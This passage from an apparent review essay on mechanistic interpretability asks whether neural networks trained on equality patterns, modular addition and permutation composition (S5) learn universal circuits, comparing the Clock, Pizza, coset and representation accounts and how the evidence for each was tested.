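The vocabulary result is the most informative, because the networks with 100 tokens solved the task and still had a low flip rate. Vocabulary size may matter because a network with few tokens can do well by learning about particular ones. With 50 tokens, there are only 4,900 possible finished examples across the two rules, so each would appear about 400 times in a training set of 2 million prompts. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 200 million, so the training set can contain at most 1% of them.

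Networks trained on 200 examples failed on new prompts, so their low flip rate reflects a failure to learn the task rather than another way of solving it. The ten rules were five items long and the two rules were three, so length may have contributed to the difference between their results.

For the last row, Li and Webb made some tokens appear only as A or only as B during training, then swapped these roles in the test prompts. The networks were nearly perfect on prompts that kept the training roles, even when every token was tied to one role. With a small vocabulary, the most biased networks failed on the swapped prompts. Li and Webb measured the flip rate on these prompts, so the low rate may partly reflect a failure to handle unfamiliar prompts. With 10,000 tokens, networks handled the swap perfectly at every level of bias.

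Diversity also affects when the abstract code appears. Li and Webb measured the flip rates for different vocabulary sizes and numbers of rules when each network first reached 95% accuracy. With 50 or 100 tokens, the rate rose sharply much later in training. The timing also depended on the network's size. When trained with 50 tokens, a two-layer transformer had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy converged, while the standard 12-layer one had a rate of 0%. The larger network took about 6.5 times as long to develop the code as to solve the task. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the shortcut. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also reports that two layers are enough to learn an abstract template.

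Still, the comparison with GPT-2 supports their emphasis on data. Yang and colleagues found almost no symbol abstraction heads in GPT-2 small, but a network of the same design developed them when Li and Webb trained it on the pattern task. The design therefore can't explain why GPT-2 small has so few.

### Networks without attention

Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that seem useful for comparing items. One variant had separate MLP weights for each position, and another used the same weights for queries, keys and values. Both reached a flip rate of 100% with 10,000 tokens. A third replaced the dot product between queries and keys with a small MLP and reached about 90%, with more variation between runs.

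A plain MLP, which receives all the tokens at once and has no attention heads, had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. The rate fell as token bias increased, much as it did in the transformer. The MLP took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. In a second task, a prompt such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" requires the answer "tall", so the network must match the two Bobs. Both the transformer and an MLP had a flip rate of 100% on this task.

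How the MLP does this is unknown. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, describe one way for an MLP to recognize sameness, which needs just four hidden units. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the numbers that represent the two items, the units compute

|S₁ + S₂| − ρ|S₁ − S₂|

where ρ is a large positive number. A positive result means "same". Each absolute value takes two units, since |s| = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s). This is the identity circuit for a ReLU network with a plus sign in place of the minus.

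For two copies of (2, 1), both sums are 3, so the result is 6. For (2, 1) and (1, −2), the sums are 3 and −1, and with ρ = 10 the result is 2 − 40 = −38. The circuit makes mistakes when different items have nearly equal sums. For random pairs of different items, it is correct with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, or about 94% when ρ = 10. A larger network could reduce these errors by comparing the items in several ways.

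Tong and Pehlevan also found that MLPs of one design can learn sameness in two ways, depending on how much training changes the hidden units. When the units changed a lot, they developed the structure of the four-unit circuit. Their weights for the two items became either equal or opposite, and the network generalized to new items after seeing relatively few. When the units stayed close to their random starting state, the network could still learn the task but needed many more items, especially when each item was a long list of numbers. Training settings can therefore determine the mechanism even when the architecture and task stay the same, so diverse data can't be the whole explanation.

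### Does a matching signature mean a matching circuit?

A transformer and an MLP can both have a flip rate of 100%, although the MLP has no heads that could correspond to the transformer's symbol abstraction heads. The flip rate can therefore show that two networks both compute which rule applies, and that this intermediate value affects their answers, but not that they share components or connections. Sharing an intermediate value is a looser match than sharing components, but it requires more than equal outputs, since the networks trained on 100 tokens reached 95% accuracy with a flip rate of only 5%.

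The test is also less specific in an MLP. In a transformer, Li and Webb changed the stream at one position. An MLP of this kind has no separate stream for each position, so they added the change to its whole hidden state in every layer. A network could pass the test regardless of where or how it computed the rule, as long as it stored the result in roughly the same form for all tokens. Because Li and Webb swapped averages within each network, their results also don't show that one network could use another's representation of the rule, even after translation.

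The evidence thus favors a weak form of universality, for only part of the computation. Networks trained on diverse data tend to develop an abstract code for the pattern of equality. They can develop this code with or without attention, and transformers differ in how they use it. The strong form of universality remains untested for this task. Li and Webb trained several seeds of each design but compared the seeds' flip rates, not their heads. To test the strong form, researchers would have to find the symbol abstraction heads in each seed, match them across networks, and check whether the same later components read their output.

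## Do networks trained on modular addition learn one algorithm?

Modular addition tests composition directly, because adding two numbers composes two turns of a dial. The turns form a cyclic group, so repeating a one-step turn produces all the others. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, call the task canonical because it is simple to define but has surprisingly complex learning dynamics. It is also small enough for researchers to check a network's answer to every pair of numbers, since 59 numbers give only 3,481 pairs.

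Researchers also use the task to study grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples, does badly on other examples for a long time, and then abruptly learns to answer those too. Researchers who looked inside such networks after grokking found that the networks used geometry to add.

### Adding numbers as angles

For addition modulo 6, the numbers 0 to 5 can be placed around a circle, 60° apart, starting with 0 at 0°. Then 4 is at 240° and 5 is at 300°. Their angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, and the number at 180° is 3. This is correct because 4 + 5 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 6.

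The numbers don't have to go around the circle in their usual order. In general, a number a out of n can sit at the angle

θₐ = 360° × k × a / n

where k is a whole number called the frequency. Networks usually learn several circles with different frequencies. The circles can appear at both ends of a network, as Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) found in *Beyond Neural Collapse* for the input vectors and the output weights of networks trained modulo 97. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar circular coordinates in networks that generate an image of the answer.

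A network stores the coordinates of a point, cos θ and sin θ, and not the angle itself. To get the coordinates of the summed angle, it would have to multiply:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

sin(θₐ + θ_b) = sin θₐ cos θ_b + cos θₐ sin θ_b

ReLU units don't multiply their inputs, so it matters how a network gets around this.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described two solutions. The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had already found in a transformer, carries out the multiplication with the help of attention, since a head multiplies the values it moves by its attention weights. It then scores each candidate answer c as

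cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. For 4 and 5 modulo 6, the midpoint lies in the direction of 270°, and doubling that angle gives 540°, so the answer is again 3. For 1 and 2, the midpoint lies at 90°, and doubling gives 180°, which is also 3. The two midpoints are on opposite sides of the center but on the same line through it. Each answer has its own line, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza. Doubling an angle requires only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The resulting score is

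|cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. It is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other, so the algorithm fails for those pairs. Modulo 6, for example, the pairs 0 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 5 all have their midpoint at the center, although their sums are 3, 5 and 1. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. Each frequency puts different pairs opposite each other, so several circles can make up for the weakness of each.

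Neither algorithm needs a separate circuit for the identity element. The number 0 has an angle of 0°, so adding it leaves the other number's angle unchanged. But in the Pizza algorithm, the signal for a + 0 is weak when a is nearly opposite 0 on the circle.

### The evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of two designs on addition modulo 59. One had standard attention heads, which learn where to attend, and the other had heads that attended equally to both numbers. Networks of both designs represented the numbers as points on circles and got every answer right. But two networks, one of each design, differed on several tests of how they computed the answers.

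The first test, gradient symmetricity, measures whether small changes to the two input vectors have the same effect on the output. They should if the network uses Pizza, which depends only on the sum of the two vectors, but generally not if it uses Clock. The score was 99.4% with uniform attention and 33.4% with learned attention.

The second, distance irrelevance, is

(average spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b) / (its spread among all pairs)

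A low value means the score depends mostly on the difference between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. The value was 0.17 with uniform attention and 0.85 with learned attention.

Zhong and colleagues also removed everything from the input vectors except a single circle. The uniform-attention network then failed completely at certain differences between a and b, and its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when three circles were kept. The other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference, and it reached 100% with three circles. For the single circles of the uniform-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The Pizza formula's near-perfect fit is the informative result, because the two formulas are so similar that the Clock formula's 75% is unsurprising. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno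 and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, calculated that each formula explains 81% of the variance in data generated from the other.

Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with mixtures of uniform and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the algorithm the networks learned changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a higher share before it changed. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms, on different circles. After several tries, the researchers also found a very wide network that used Pizza even with fully learned attention.

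This looked like a serious problem for universality. The task was simple, the training data were the same, and both kinds of network were perfectly accurate, yet a modest change in design changed the algorithm. The strong form could still be true if networks of different designs learned different algorithms, but the mixed networks, and the wide network that needed several tries, suggested that networks of the same design could differ too. Also, only 34% of the accurate one-layer networks, and about 6% to 12% of deeper ones, had clearly circular input vectors. In the others, the vectors formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left unexplained.

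### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks follow a single algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, since 6 = 2 × 3, and 2 and 3 have no common factor, the remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3 together determine a number modulo 6.

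For 4 + 5, the remainders modulo 3 are 1 and 2, which add up to 0, so the answer must be 0 or 3. Modulo 2, the remainders are 0 and 1, so the answer must be 1, 3 or 5. Only 3 is in both sets. Sets like {0, 3} and {1, 3, 5}, whose members are evenly spaced around the circle, are called cosets.

Circles can carry out the same procedure. At frequency 2, the numbers 0 and 3 land on the same point, as do 1 and 4, and 2 and 5. At frequency 3, all even numbers land on one point and all odd numbers on another. Adding up the Clock scores for the two frequencies finds the number that is in both cosets:

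| Candidate answer to 4 + 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Score at frequency 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller problems to break into, and its only cosets are single numbers and the whole group. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets. Consider a unit whose response to one of the inputs is a wave with frequency 11 that peaks at 0. Modulo 66, it responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60, which is an exact coset. Modulo 67, a step of 6 goes 66/67 of the way around the circle, so the response to 6 is slightly weaker than to 0, and the response to 12 is slightly weaker again. An approximate coset consists of a number c and those reached from it by taking steps of a fixed size d in both directions:

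{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

Here d is 6. If the unit is active wherever its wave is positive, it covers 16 steps each way, or 33 of the 67 numbers.

In this account, each frequency favors an approximate coset that contains the answer, and the network sums the contributions from all the frequencies. Clock and Pizza are then two ways to implement the same procedure.

The analogy with the theorem is imperfect, because extra frequencies serve different purposes in the two cases. Modulo 6, they can supply missing information, since frequency 2 alone cannot distinguish 0 from 3. Modulo a prime such as 59, every nonzero frequency gives each number its own point on the circle, so one frequency is enough in principle, and extra ones make the answer more robust. With one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores cos(360°/59), or about 0.994. Zhong and colleagues'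 uniform-attention network used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Adding the Clock scores for these three with equal weights gives the correct answer 3 and the best wrong answer about 1.94, which increases the lead from 0.006 to 1.06.

McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks m frequencies at random, the correct answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

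m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

A wrong answer can score nearly as high as the correct one only if the two lie close together on nearly every circle, and each added circle makes this less likely. For an even chance that the correct answer leads by about 0.16m, the condition simplifies to m > ln n, where m is the number of frequencies and n is the modulus. This threshold is about 4.5 for a modulus near 90, and doubling the modulus raises it by only 0.7. The derivation is approximate, and it shows how many frequencies would be enough without predicting how many training will produce.

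The experiments agree with the estimate for most designs. In networks with trainable input vectors, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, which ranged up to several thousand. McCracken and colleagues also replaced the units of trained networks with fitted waves, and accuracy usually stayed at 100% over a wide range of learning rates and weight decays, with ten seeds for each combination. In transformers, fitting the units after the first layer also required terms that depend directly on a + b, as in the Clock formula.

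The account may also explain the strange curves. When McCracken and colleagues plotted two main directions of the input vectors against each other, they saw a circle if both had the same frequency and a more complicated curve if the frequencies differed. The networks may therefore have contained ordinary circles, and the strange curves may have appeared because directions from different circles were plotted against each other. The published plots come from a single network, so they don't show that this explains every case.

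### Comparing the shapes inside the networks

Two networks could both use waves and still combine them differently. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared the networks just after attention, where Clock and Pizza should differ. They trained the two transformer designs and two MLPs on addition modulo 59. One MLP received the sum of the two input vectors, and the other received them side by side.

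They grouped the units of the first MLP layer by frequency and treated each group's inputs as coordinates, so that every pair (a, b) became a point in space. If a network has already added the angles, as in the Clock algorithm, all pairs with the same sum land on the same point and the points form a circle. If it has only added the vectors, as in Pizza, they fill a disc:

(cos θₐ + cos θ_b, sin θₐ + sin θ_b)

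If it has kept the two numbers separate, they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which takes four coordinates:

(cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b, sin θ_b)

The researchers applied this test to the two trained transformers that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples of Clock and Pizza. Both gave a disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. The MLP that received the sum also gave a disc, but the other MLP gave a torus.

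Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in many more networks, 703 in total according to the main text but 703 of each design according to the appendix. For each unit, they recorded which pair (a, b) activated it most. In a disc, a unit's wave has the same phase for both numbers, so the pair that activates it most should have a equal to b. They compared designs by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It was 0.034 between the two transformer designs (or 0.024, according to a figure caption in the same paper) and 0.17 to 0.20 between either of them and the MLP with a torus.

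They also counted the holes in the shapes by computer, using networks with one to three layers and 100 random seeds for each kind of network. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. Both transformer designs mostly had discs in the first layer, and had discs or circles in later layers.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two designs implement the same algorithm and that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice." The disc is good evidence against the original description of the learned-attention network, in which attention alone adds the angles. The broader conclusion is less secure. The difference between the two transformer designs was small but statistically significant, and on gradient symmetricity it was large, with a discrepancy of 0.775. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also note that some first-layer units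 in the learned-attention networks contain a term in a + b, which suggests that attention does part of the multiplication. And although the two original example networks have the same shape in one layer, they still differ in how much their output depends on a − b, with distance irrelevance of 0.17 in one and 0.85 in the other.

### A discovery or a loose description?

Sun and Toneva's bound implies that a vague enough description fits any two networks. A shared description counts as a discovery if it rules out some networks that solve the task equally well and makes predictions that could have failed.

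The unified account passes this test only in part. Its claim about approximate cosets adds almost nothing to the claim that units have wave-shaped responses. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that "all sinusoidal functions" satisfy their theorem about these cosets. Their definition also allows any step size and any number of steps, so even the consecutive numbers from 20 to 40 qualify, with a step of 1.

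The account is flexible enough to fit opposite results on exact cosets. Networks trained modulo 66 disproportionately learned frequencies that give exact cosets, and the paper treats this as strong evidence for the account. MLPs trained modulo 91 (7 × 13) did not, over 100,000 seeds. The paper treats this as strong evidence too, because networks then behave the same way for prime and composite moduli. Each reading is reasonable by itself, but if both outcomes support the account, neither tests it much.

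The similarity between the shapes also follows partly from the designs themselves. If the input vectors lie on circles, every design that processes them linearly before the first MLP layer, which includes both MLPs and the transformer with uniform attention, must produce a torus or a projection of one. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group all four designs together because a disc is a linear projection of a torus, but only the disc in the networks with learned attention is informative, since only those networks could have produced a different shape.

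The claim that units respond in waves could have been false. A network could in principle solve the task with a lookup table of 3,481 entries, and replacing its units with waves would then ruin its accuracy. Training also doesn't always lead to waves. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves that a single ReLU unit trained on the task can switch off permanently, or memorize one sum, with its weights spread evenly over all frequencies. One unit can't learn the whole table, so this doesn't refute the account for complete networks. In practice, researchers keep finding single-frequency units. He and colleagues found that all 512 units of an MLP were single-frequency, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports such units in a generalized version of the task. For groups in which the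 order of composition matters, irreducible representations take the place of frequencies.

The riskiest prediction is that networks learn a logarithmic number of frequencies, and it fails for one design. One-layer MLPs with a separate input for each number, and no trainable input vectors, learn about n/2 frequencies. A network of this kind trained by He and colleagues learned all 11 that exist modulo 23. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or trainable input vectors sharply reduces the number, but they don't know why. Either the account doesn't cover these simple MLPs, or the prediction has to be weakened to the claim that networks use several frequencies.

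Several observations would have refuted the unified account, or at least its main parts:

- accurate networks whose units cannot be replaced with waves;
- a number of frequencies that grows in proportion to the modulus even in deep networks;
- a circle in the first MLP layer of learned-attention networks, which would have confirmed the original Clock and undermined the claim that they match Pizza networks.

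The first two did not happen in the deeper networks that McCracken and colleagues tested, and the third was rare at most. A stricter test would be to delete frequencies and predict the exact mistakes. In the example modulo 6, a network left with only frequency 2 should confuse 3 with 0, but never with 1. Sager and colleagues ran a similar test for addition modulo 31. Accuracy was 57% when they kept only the four strongest of 15 frequencies, and 21% when they kept four random ones. They did not report whether the wrong answers were the ones that the remaining frequencies could not separate from the correct answers.

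Their study also shows that networks can share an algorithm but have different circuits. They trained MLPs with many learning rules, and every rule that led to grokking gave the same wave-based computation. But the effective number of units in the first hidden layer varied. It was about 154 of 256 under ordinary training, about 123 under a rule called Lion, and 254 when every unit received an equally strong learning signal. Distance irrelevance was at least 0.97 in all of these networks, which rules out Pizza. This fits the earlier results, since the networks received their two numbers side by side, like the MLP with a torus. The wave formula explained only 42% to 90% of the variance in the networks' scores, but in the two kinds of network where they tested it further, the fitted formula alone gave the right answer for every pair held out of training.

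The frequencies also vary from seed to seed. McCracken and colleagues found every frequency about equally often over 100,000 seeds, both modulo 89 and modulo 91. There are 44 possible frequencies modulo 89, so if four or five were chosen independently for each network, two networks would have the same set less than once in 100,000 pairs. For a prime modulus, the variation is partly a difference in labels, because multiplying every number by the same factor can turn any frequency into any other while leaving the addition table intact. But relabeling doesn't explain all of it, since it can't turn the frequencies 1 and 2 into 1 and 3. The networks therefore support weak universality, because they share a method based on waves, but they are evidence against strong universality, even when only the seed differs.

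## What do networks learn when trained to compose permutations?

Modular addition is an easy case of composition, because 4 + 5 and 5 + 4 give the same answer. For most operations, the order matters. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but swapping the last two first gives CAB. These rearrangements are called permutations, and the permutations of n items form a group, the symmetric group Sₙ, whose identity element moves nothing. Every finite group has a copy inside some Sₙ, so a network that could compose all permutations could in principle compose the members of any finite group.

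### Permutations as matrices

A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each member a, so that multiplying the matrices matches composing the members:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

Here ab means "a after b". For three letters, one can start with 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates. Shuffling never changes the sum of the coordinates, so one can set that part aside and describe the rest with 2 × 2 matrices:

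| Permutation | ABC becomes | Rows of the matrix | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move nothing | ABC | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 |
| Swap the first two | BAC | (−1, 1), (0, 1) | 0 |
| Swap the last two | ACB | (1, 0), (1, −1) | 0 |
| Swap the outer two | CBA | (0, −1), (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Swap the last two, then the first two | CAB | (0, −1), (1, −1) | −1 |
| Swap the first two, then the last two | BCA | (−1, 1), (−1, 0) | −1 |

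The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. In this table, it is always one less than the number of letters that stay in place.

These 2 × 2 matrices form an irreducible representation, meaning they can't be split into smaller ones. Each finite group has a fixed list of irreducible representations. S₃ has two others, both made of single numbers. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every permutation, and the sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The squares of the matrix sizes add up to the number of members in the group, which for S₃ is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. S₅ has 120 members, and its irreducible representations have sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. One of the two with size 4, the standard representation, is the counterpart of the table above. The other, sign-standard, is the standard representation multiplied by the sign.

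For modular addition, the main irreducible representations are rotations of a circle, one for each frequency. The circles that networks learn for addition are therefore a special case of irreducible representations, which every finite group has.

### The representation algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues propose that networks compose group members in three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
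2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which equals the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹).

The score is highest when abc⁻¹ is the identity element, which happens exactly when c = ab. The trace of a permutation's matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues. These all have size 1, because repeating a permutation enough times brings every item back to where it started, so some power of its matrix is the identity matrix. So if the matrix is d × d, its trace can reach d only if every eigenvalue is 1, which makes the matrix the identity. Some representations, such as the sign, also assign the identity matrix to other permutations, so the sign alone can only narrow the answer down to half the group.

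In the standard representation, the score of c is one less than the number of items that ab and c put in the same place. With five items, the right answer scores 4. A wrong answer scores at most 2, because two different permutations can agree on at most three of the five items.

The network therefore uses the identity element to read out the composite. The readout resembles a test for sameness, because abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when ab equals c. It doesn't require a special circuit for copying or for handling the identity as an input. The Clock algorithm for addition uses the same kind of test, since its score is half the trace of a rotation matrix.

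### Evidence from a network trained on S₅

Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and separate input weights for a and b. They trained it on 40% of the 14,400 pairs, and it showed grokking, as networks trained on addition often do.

If the network follows the algorithm, its 120 output scores should be a weighted sum of traces. The scores correlated with the traces for the standard representation (0.767) and the sign representation (0.509), but not with any others. Together, these two traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Replacing the scores with these two traces reduced the loss on unseen pairs by 70%, so the rest of the variance did not help on those pairs.

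The weights and activations fit the same two representations. The input weights used only 17 of the 120 available dimensions, 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign. Of the hidden units, 119 were used only for the standard representation, seven were used only for the sign, and two were never active. Removing the part of the hidden layer that carries ρ(ab) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that carry ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately had no effect.

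For the sign, the multiplication is simple enough to read directly from the weights. If s and t are the signs of a and b, each either 1 or −1, then

|s + t| − |s − t| = 2st

and four ReLU units can compute the left-hand side. This is the circuit that Tong and Pehlevan described for recognizing sameness, with its constant set to 1. The match makes sense, because the product of two signs is 1 exactly when they are the same. For the 4 × 4 matrices, Chughtai and colleagues recovered ρ(ab) from the activations but did not work out how the ReLU units produce it.

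### One family of circuits, but different choices

Chughtai and colleagues then trained MLPs and one-layer transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination. The groups included S₅, S₆, two kinds of modular addition, and the symmetries of two regular polygons. On average, the representations that each network had learned explained at least 93% of the variance in its input and output weights.

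The algorithm predicted the output scores less consistently, explaining about half of the variance for MLPs trained on the polygon groups and only 39% for one of the S₅ networks. Chughtai and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU units, which can only approximate matrix multiplication and leave extra terms in the output. That is plausible, but the lower figures also mean that the main network was one of the cases that fit the algorithm best.

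The representations a network learned depended on the seed. Across 50 MLPs trained on S₅, the sign and standard representations were the most common. Sign-standard and the two 5-dimensional representations were less common, and no network learned the 6-dimensional one. Most networks learned two representations, but some learned more. Four MLPs trained on addition modulo 113 each learned between 10 and 15 frequencies, and no frequency appeared in all four.

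For modular addition, some of this variation is only a difference in labels, but not for S₅. Renumbering the five items leaves each irreducible representation essentially unchanged, so a network that uses 5 × 5 matrices differs from one that uses only 4 × 4 matrices however the items are numbered. The S₅ results are therefore clearer evidence against strong universality.

Chughtai and colleagues call their result weak universality because there is one possible circuit for each representation, and each network learns a selection of them. They compare the set of circuits to a periodic table. S₅ has six nontrivial representations, and they found only two of the six circuits in their main network. Someone who studied only that network would have understood the principle but missed most of the circuits that other seeds produce.

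The researchers were puzzled that networks learned the standard representation more often than sign-standard, even though both use 4 × 4 matrices and sign-standard performs better for the same total weight size.

### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied networks of the same design and reached a different conclusion. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, they trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. They noticed that the input a hidden unit receives from each permutation takes only a few distinct values. For example, the input from b might depend only on where b moves item 5. It then has five possible values, each shared by 24 permutations. Each set of 24 is an exact coset, unlike the approximate cosets in addition modulo a prime.

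In their worked example, a unit tests whether ab moves item 5 to position 1:

| Position k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from b, if b moves item 5 to position k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Input from a, if a moves whatever is at position k to position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

Since b acts first, ab moves item 5 to position 1 exactly when both inputs correspond to the same k. The inputs sum to zero in that case and no other. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative sums too, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed. One of the two units is then active exactly when ab is outside the coset, and its output weights lower the score of every candidate in the coset. There are 25 such cosets, one for each pairing of item and position, and each permutation belongs to a different set of five.

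In its simplest form, this method ranks the candidates exactly as the trace does. A candidate c loses a point for each of its five cosets that does not contain ab, so its score rises with the number of items that ab and c put in the same place. The trace in the standard representation rises with the same number. Stander and colleagues therefore argue that the correlation between output scores and traces is not evidence that the network multiplies matrices.

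Their own evidence comes from the hidden units. For each unit, they searched all 156 subgroups of S₅, or all 1,455 of S₆, for one whose cosets explained the unit's values. For over 99% of units, grouping the values by the cosets of at least one subgroup reduced their variance, usually to almost nothing. Removing the other units did not affect accuracy in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, and lowered it to 98% and 99% in the remaining two.

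They also tested the predicted cancellation between the inputs from a and b. Reversing the sign of one input reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both left it at 100%. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which responds to any nonzero sum, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The representation algorithm doesn't predict this improvement.

Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks store or multiply matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. They also point out that cosets and representations don't correspond one to one, and that the output weights seem to follow cosets. The output weights of units for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. Between units for related but different subgroups, the correlation was about zero, even though such units often share a representation.

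The two teams had complete access to very small networks, could test every possible input and knew the mathematics of the task, yet they proposed different algorithms.

### An account that covers both

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argues that each earlier account found a real property of the units but did not explain how the units work together. The coset account requires certain inputs to cancel, but many sets of values meet that requirement, including some that would make a poor network. The representation account does not explain the ReLU step.

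Wu and colleagues begin with what they call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that a representation's matrices only shuffle among themselves. In the standard representation of S₃, a ρ-set is the three corners of a triangle. For S₅, it is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each item being permuted. In the weights of networks trained on other groups, they found sets that form a tetrahedron and an icosahedron.

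Each hidden unit corresponds to a pair of vectors u and v from the set, along with a direction w that is the same for all pairs. Up to scaling, its weights are

- input from a: uᵀρ(a)w
- input from b: −wᵀρ(b)v
- output to candidate c: −uᵀρ(c)v

For S₅, there are 25 pairs, so 25 units are enough for a complete circuit. Because the matrices only shuffle the vectors, one can rearrange the sum over all the pairs into

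score of c = −Σ uᵀρ(g)v · ReLU(wᵀ(u − v)), where g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹

The score is highest when c = ab, which is exactly when the element g is the identity. If the five vectors for S₅ have length 1, then uᵀρ(g)v is 1 when ρ(g) moves v onto u, and −¼ otherwise. When g is the identity, the value is 1 only if u = v, but then u − v is zero and the ReLU term disappears, so there is no penalty. Any other g moves some vectors onto different ones, and at least one of these pairs lowers the score, provided that w distinguishes all five vectors. The correct answer is again the one that makes g the identity, but no unit has to multiply two matrices.

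This explains both sets of findings. Each unit uses entries from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. The unit's input from a depends only on which of the five vectors ρ(a) moves onto u, so it takes only five values. The permutations that move the same vector onto u form one of the cosets that Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that a set of input weights has this form exactly when it has both properties.

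The account also explains why networks learn sign-standard less often than the standard representation. The smallest suitable set for sign-standard has ten vectors instead of five, so a complete circuit needs 100 units instead of 25. Ranking the representations of S₅ by the size of this set gives the same order as ranking them by how often Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned them. Wu and colleagues knew those frequencies in advance, so the account explains them only after the fact.

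### Compact proofs

To test their account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network. One can always measure accuracy by running every pair, but that requires no understanding. If an account captures how the network works, it should allow a shortcut. Their program works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealized network that follows the account exactly.
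2. It calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealized network. This lead is the same for every pair, because the scores depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so a single run is enough.
3. For each pair, it calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

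They ran the program on 100 networks trained on S₅, all of which were almost perfectly accurate. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of them, and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. The guaranteed accuracy averaged only 50.4%, because it was either nearly 100% or zero for most networks.

Many of the failures had an identifiable cause. In some networks, w varied from pair to pair. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no unit. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the sum in another way, but they have not shown how. Of all the networks, 45% had one or both problems, and the average guarantee for the rest was 91.7%.

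A similar program based on the coset account gave a guarantee of zero for every network. Wu and colleagues caution that they may have translated that account too pessimistically, and a zero guarantee doesn't prove an explanation wrong. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not have been using the coset method as described, and got results in the same direction. Those interventions are therefore weaker evidence for the coset account than they seemed.

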